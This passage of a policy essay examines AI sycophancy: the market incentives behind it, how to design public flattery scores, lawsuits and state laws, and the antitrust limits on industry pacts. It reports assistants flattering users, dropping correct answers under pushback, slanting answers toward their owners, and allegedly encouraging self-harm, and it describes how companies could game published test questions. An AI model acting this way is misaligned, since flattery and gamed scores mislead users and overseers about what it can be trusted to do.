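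A public provider, such as a government-funded assistant, wouldn't need to win users to survive. It could also give people candid answers to compare with those from their usual assistant, even if few of them used it every day. But the provider would then depend on the government for its revenue. Ellman and Germano show that their result about advertisers' threats applies to anyone who can withdraw a large share of a newspaper's revenue, and they give examples of politicians in Spain and Catalonia who influenced the media through subsidies, bulk subscriptions and cheap credit. Long-term funding that ministers can't easily cut would reduce this risk.

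Both kinds of owner can withstand losing users for the sake of honesty, but they can also withstand losing them for a political cause. Protection from users' wishes removes the pressure to pander, along with whatever pressure users put on owners to keep their own views out of the answers. xAI's models already treat their maker more favorably than its rivals on one test, and Grok's answers on transgender rights match Elon Musk's public position.

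### Matching structures to causes

| Structure | Cause of pandering it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscriptions | Revenue that rises with time spent | Users willingly pay for agreement |
| Competition for users whom advertisers value | Advertisers' wish to suppress unwelcome facts | Advertisers threaten to leave, or users can't see accuracy |
| Employers as buyers | Individuals' inability to tell agreement from accuracy | Employers follow staff ratings, and don't test personal advice |
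| Companies with different sources of revenue | Every company's profiting from the same bad decision | All of them still gain from flattery |
| Consulting several assistants | Facts that one assistant leaves out | The assistants take the same hint and omit the same facts |
| Portable memory | Users' reluctance to leave a product that serves them badly | Users leave candid companies too |
| Routing by checked results | Choosing one assistant for everything by its manner | The router relies on clicks or accepts payment |
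| Mission-bound or public control | The loss of users from being candid alone | Money runs out, or owners impose their own slant |

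## Rules, audits and joint standards

If only one company makes its AI candid, it loses users partly because they can't see the value of its candor. Published test scores could show them. Lawsuits and regulation could make flattery more expensive, and an agreement among companies could mean that none has to be candid alone.

### What a public sycophancy score would need

A useful score needs a definition that separates flattery from things that resemble it, and researchers still disagree about how to draw that line. Batzner and colleagues point out problems with the common methods. Tests that describe the user to the model can pick up harmless personalization as well as sycophancy. Asking "Are you sure?" may show only that the model's answers are unstable. If a second model judges the answers, its own biases affect the score.

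Testers could avoid the disagreement by publishing a narrower measure under a plainer name. They could show a model the same business plan several times, presenting it as either the user's own or a stranger's. If the model gives the plan 50 out of 100 when it belongs to a stranger and 70 when it belongs to the user, testers can measure the 20-point shift in the user's favor without knowing what the plan is worth. This would miss a model that praises everyone's plans, so the test would also need some plans with a known fatal flaw.

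The test also has to distinguish giving in from accepting a valid correction, so it needs some questions on which the user is right. Otherwise a model could earn a perfect score by disagreeing with every user. SycEval, which Iyer summarizes, reports sycophancy in 58.19% of interactions, but that total includes cases where the user was right and the model corrected itself, which should not count against the model. Simply telling a model that it was wrong produced the most changes to a right answer, while objections that cited sources produced the most changes to a wrong one. A test that used only simple objections could therefore miss the kind that misleads models most.

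Conversations need to be long, because nearly all the failures in Pulipaka and colleagues' test came after the first reply. Substance and tone also need separate scores. If model X tilted its conclusions in 40% of conversations and used a fawning tone in 10%, while model Y tilted its conclusions in 10% and fawned in 40%, both would average 25%, but someone deciding whether to sign a contract should choose Y.

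Companies will train for any score that affects sales. If the questions are public, a model can learn to be candid on those questions and almost no others. A company might cut its pandering rate from 40% to 5% on 1,000 published questions but only to 35% on similar ones it has never seen, so the published score would exaggerate the improvement sevenfold. The tester needs new hidden questions for each test, because the company's servers receive them during the test. The tester also has to use the same app as ordinary customers, with its memory and default settings. Llama 4's high rating on Arena, for example, belonged to a version that nobody could download.

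Small differences shouldn't decide a ranking. With 400 conversations and a true rate of 30%, chance alone can easily move the result by 4 points in either direction. Broad grades would be less misleading than a ranking by exact percentages.

An auditor with access to the company could check things that no outside test can, such as how much weight training gives to thumbs-up clicks and whether managers released a version that their own testers had doubts about. Both would have been useful to know about OpenAI in April 2025.

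### How many users have to respond

In the two-company game, a candid company facing a flatterer has 40 of 100 users, instead of the 50 it would have if it flattered too. Suppose it loses those 10 users because of its tone, and then a trusted score appears. The candid company gets back to 50 if 10 of the flatterer's 60 users, or one in six, switch because of the score. If 15 switch, it has 55 users and the flatterer has 45, so both companies do better by being candid. If only 5 switch, both still flatter.

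Many users will never see the score, which makes it harder to get one in six of the flatterer's users to switch. If only a quarter of them, or 15 people, see it, two-thirds of those 15 have to switch. People who want flattery can also use the score to find it. If 4 of them leave the candid company, 14 people have to move the other way.

The candid company needs fewer customers to respond to the score if it makes its tone warmer without changing its advice. If that wins back 6 of the 10 lost users, only 4 have to respond. The number also depends on who responds, since five business customers worth $40 each make up for ten lost consumers worth $20 each.

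A published score can make honesty visible to users only if they had been mistaking flattery for good advice. The chatbot experiments suggest this mistake is common, but they didn't test whether a published score would change users' choices.

If a score lets buyers see how candid an AI is, companies may reserve candor for subscribers, as Shaked and Sutton's model suggests. Preventing that would require a minimum standard as well as a score.

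### What the lawsuits would make companies pay for

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe 13 complaints filed against OpenAI on two days in October. Five came from private plaintiffs and eight from state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel brought four of the private suits, after filing a dozen in California. Courts there have combined many of the earlier cases into one proceeding.

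The private suits mostly concern severe harm. Tech Justice Law (2026) blames OpenAI's negligence for the death of a 15-year-old. A man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Some suits have little to do with flattery. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping their daughter alive.

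Character.AI and Google, which had hired the startup's founders, agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, including that of a 14-year-old in Florida. Character.AI's later bankruptcy shows a limit of relying on liability. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses private suits, and claimants must share whatever is left with other creditors. A company whose app sells for about $32 million can't pay $100 million in damages, so the threat of an award larger than it can pay adds little deterrence.

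Making even a rich company pay damages for severe harm may do little to reduce everyday flattery. A company with a million users might gain 100,000 more through flattery, each worth $20 a year, or $2 million in all. If flattery led to a death for one user in a million each year, at $10 million in damages per death, expected damages would be $11 million and flattery would be unprofitable. But a $500,000 crisis filter that prevented 95% of the deaths would cut expected damages to $550,000. The company would then gain $950,000 by buying the filter and flattering everyone.

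The filter would be well worth having. But if each of the 1.1 million users still lost $5 a year to bad advice, they would lose $5.5 million in total, and hardly anyone sues over $5. A class action could combine the claims, but they would be hard to prove together because each user got different answers.

The states' suits could have a wider effect. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, but they also dispute the claim that ChatGPT is generally "trustworthy and reliable". They cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged, and their examples of harm include poor tax advice. Courts could penalize exaggerated claims of reliability without deciding whether a particular answer was flattering. If they do, companies will have a reason to advertise more modestly, which can reduce sycophancy in Cheng and Reshidi's model.

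### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). In the letter, the state attorneys general (2025) define sycophancy as single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through overly flattering or agreeable responses. This definition covers ordinary flattery, but most of the letter's examples are deaths, psychosis and harm to children. The attorneys general partly blame training that gives too much weight to thumbs-up clicks.

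Several of its 16 demands address the incentives behind flattery. It asks companies to separate decisions about revenue from decisions about model safety, and to judge managers on safety as well as growth. It also asks them to let outside researchers test models before release and publish the findings without company permission, to submit to independent audits, and to release their own sycophancy test results before each rollout. These last demands would provide much of what a public score needs.

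The attorneys general asked for commitments by January 16, 2026, but their letter couldn't compel any. They also warned that sycophantic outputs might break existing laws on defective products and deceptive practices. Bernard and Hendrix describe suits against OpenAI by nine states, six of which had signed the letter.

### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, enacted as the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It requires a company to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to tell users that they are talking to AI if they might reasonably think otherwise. Every three hours, the company must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 or the actual damage, whichever is greater.

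An earlier draft of California's SB 243 would have required reasonable steps against emotionally manipulative ways of maximizing engagement (California Legislature, *SB 243*, 2025), but the final law does not. Legislators also removed a requirement for outside audits (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 243*, 2025).

Newer state laws mention praise, but only for minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119 in September 2026 with OpenAI's support, according to Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The table's description of that law comes from a statement its sponsors made before the signing, the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Its descriptions of the Washington and Oregon laws come from Gluck (2026), *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*.

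| Law | Status | Rule closest to ordinary flattery |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | None |
| California SB 1119 | Signed September 2026 | Reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery of minors |
| Washington HB 2225 | Takes effect January 2027 | Reasonable measures against excessive praise of minors, if designed to create attachment or prolong use |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Takes effect January 2027 | Reasonable measures against giving minors variable rewards or affirmations to maximize engagement |

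Gluck notes that the definitions in SB 243 and the Washington law could extend beyond companion apps to general assistants that can sustain a relationship over several conversations.

The word "designed" could weaken Washington's rule. A company whose model became sycophantic by accident, as OpenAI says happened in April 2025, could argue that it never designed the praise to prolong use. None of the rules on praise cover an assistant that gives no compliments but leaves out the best argument against a user's plan.

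SB 1119 brings back independent audits, with findings going to California's attorney general. The audit reports will be confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, so people won't be able to use them to choose an assistant, though they may help the state enforce the law.

The European Union's AI Act addresses severe harm more than flattery. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior and are likely to cause significant harm, a standard that praise for a weak poem would not meet. It also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, but this does not show users which way an answer is slanted.

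China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft prohibited providers from making emotional dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and it required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. Because it mainly addressed dependence, it was aimed more at companion apps than at assistants that slightly overpraise a user's work, such as a business plan.

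### Why agreeing to flatter less is legally risky

If both companies in the two-company game agreed to be candid, neither would lose users and people would get better advice. But each could gain 10 users by secretly breaking the agreement, so they would need a way to check on each other. The agreement could also collapse if a third company stayed out and flattered everyone.

A lawsuit over a different agreement shows the legal danger. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development for safety. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal deal that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google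 violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The subscribers complain that the companies agreed to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Amodei had acknowledged the problem and suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for one.

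A pact against flattery could face a similar complaint. A subscriber who enjoyed the praise could say that rivals had jointly removed something people were paying for. The companies couldn't defend the pact simply by arguing that competition was making their products worse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work.

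Companies could agree to use a common test for flattery and publish the results, or they could agree to cap praise. The test is easier to defend because each company can still decide how much its models flatter users, and customers can decide whether they mind, whereas a cap removes one way of competing. An independent body could run the test so that the companies wouldn't need to discuss future models or prices with one another. But the test changes behavior only if enough users respond to the results, while a cap would work even if users didn't know about it.

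Companies could also ask legislators to set the standard. The subscribers say they do not object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A legal minimum would bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement, though it would also give the government more say over what assistants tell people.

### Objections to regulating flattery

Some adults want an assistant that cheers them on, and it isn't obvious that the state should stop them. This is a strong objection to a ban, but it has little force against a published score, because a score leaves the choice to the user. A rule could also require assistants to be candid by default and let adults change the setting. If most people keep the default, the rule would affect far more users than it restricted.

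Rules about flattery also regulate speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed an early version of SB 243 that would have barred chatbots from offering any user unpredictable rewards. It argued that courts would apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. A ban on praising adults too much would probably face the same objection, since the ban would depend on what the chatbot says. Such rules are easier to defend if they cover only minors, but Gluck expects that even Oregon's limits on what chatbots say to minors may raise free-speech concerns.

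Rules about truth are riskier still. In their letter, the attorneys general also demand action against "delusional" outputs, which they define to include anything false or likely to mislead. An official with the power to punish false answers could use it against politically unwelcome ones, and federal purchasing rules already give the government some influence over models' politics. Testing whether a model's assessment changes with the user's identity is safer in this respect, because the tester doesn't have to decide which assessment is right.

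Compliance costs could also protect large companies from competitors. A $500,000 audit costs 50 cents per user for a company with a million users, but 0.05 cents per user for one with a billion. A small company trying to sell a candid assistant might not be able to afford to prove that it is candid. Exempting small companies would solve this, but would also exempt small companion apps, some of which may depend heavily on people who want validation. A publicly funded test would avoid both problems if the government didn't choose the questions.
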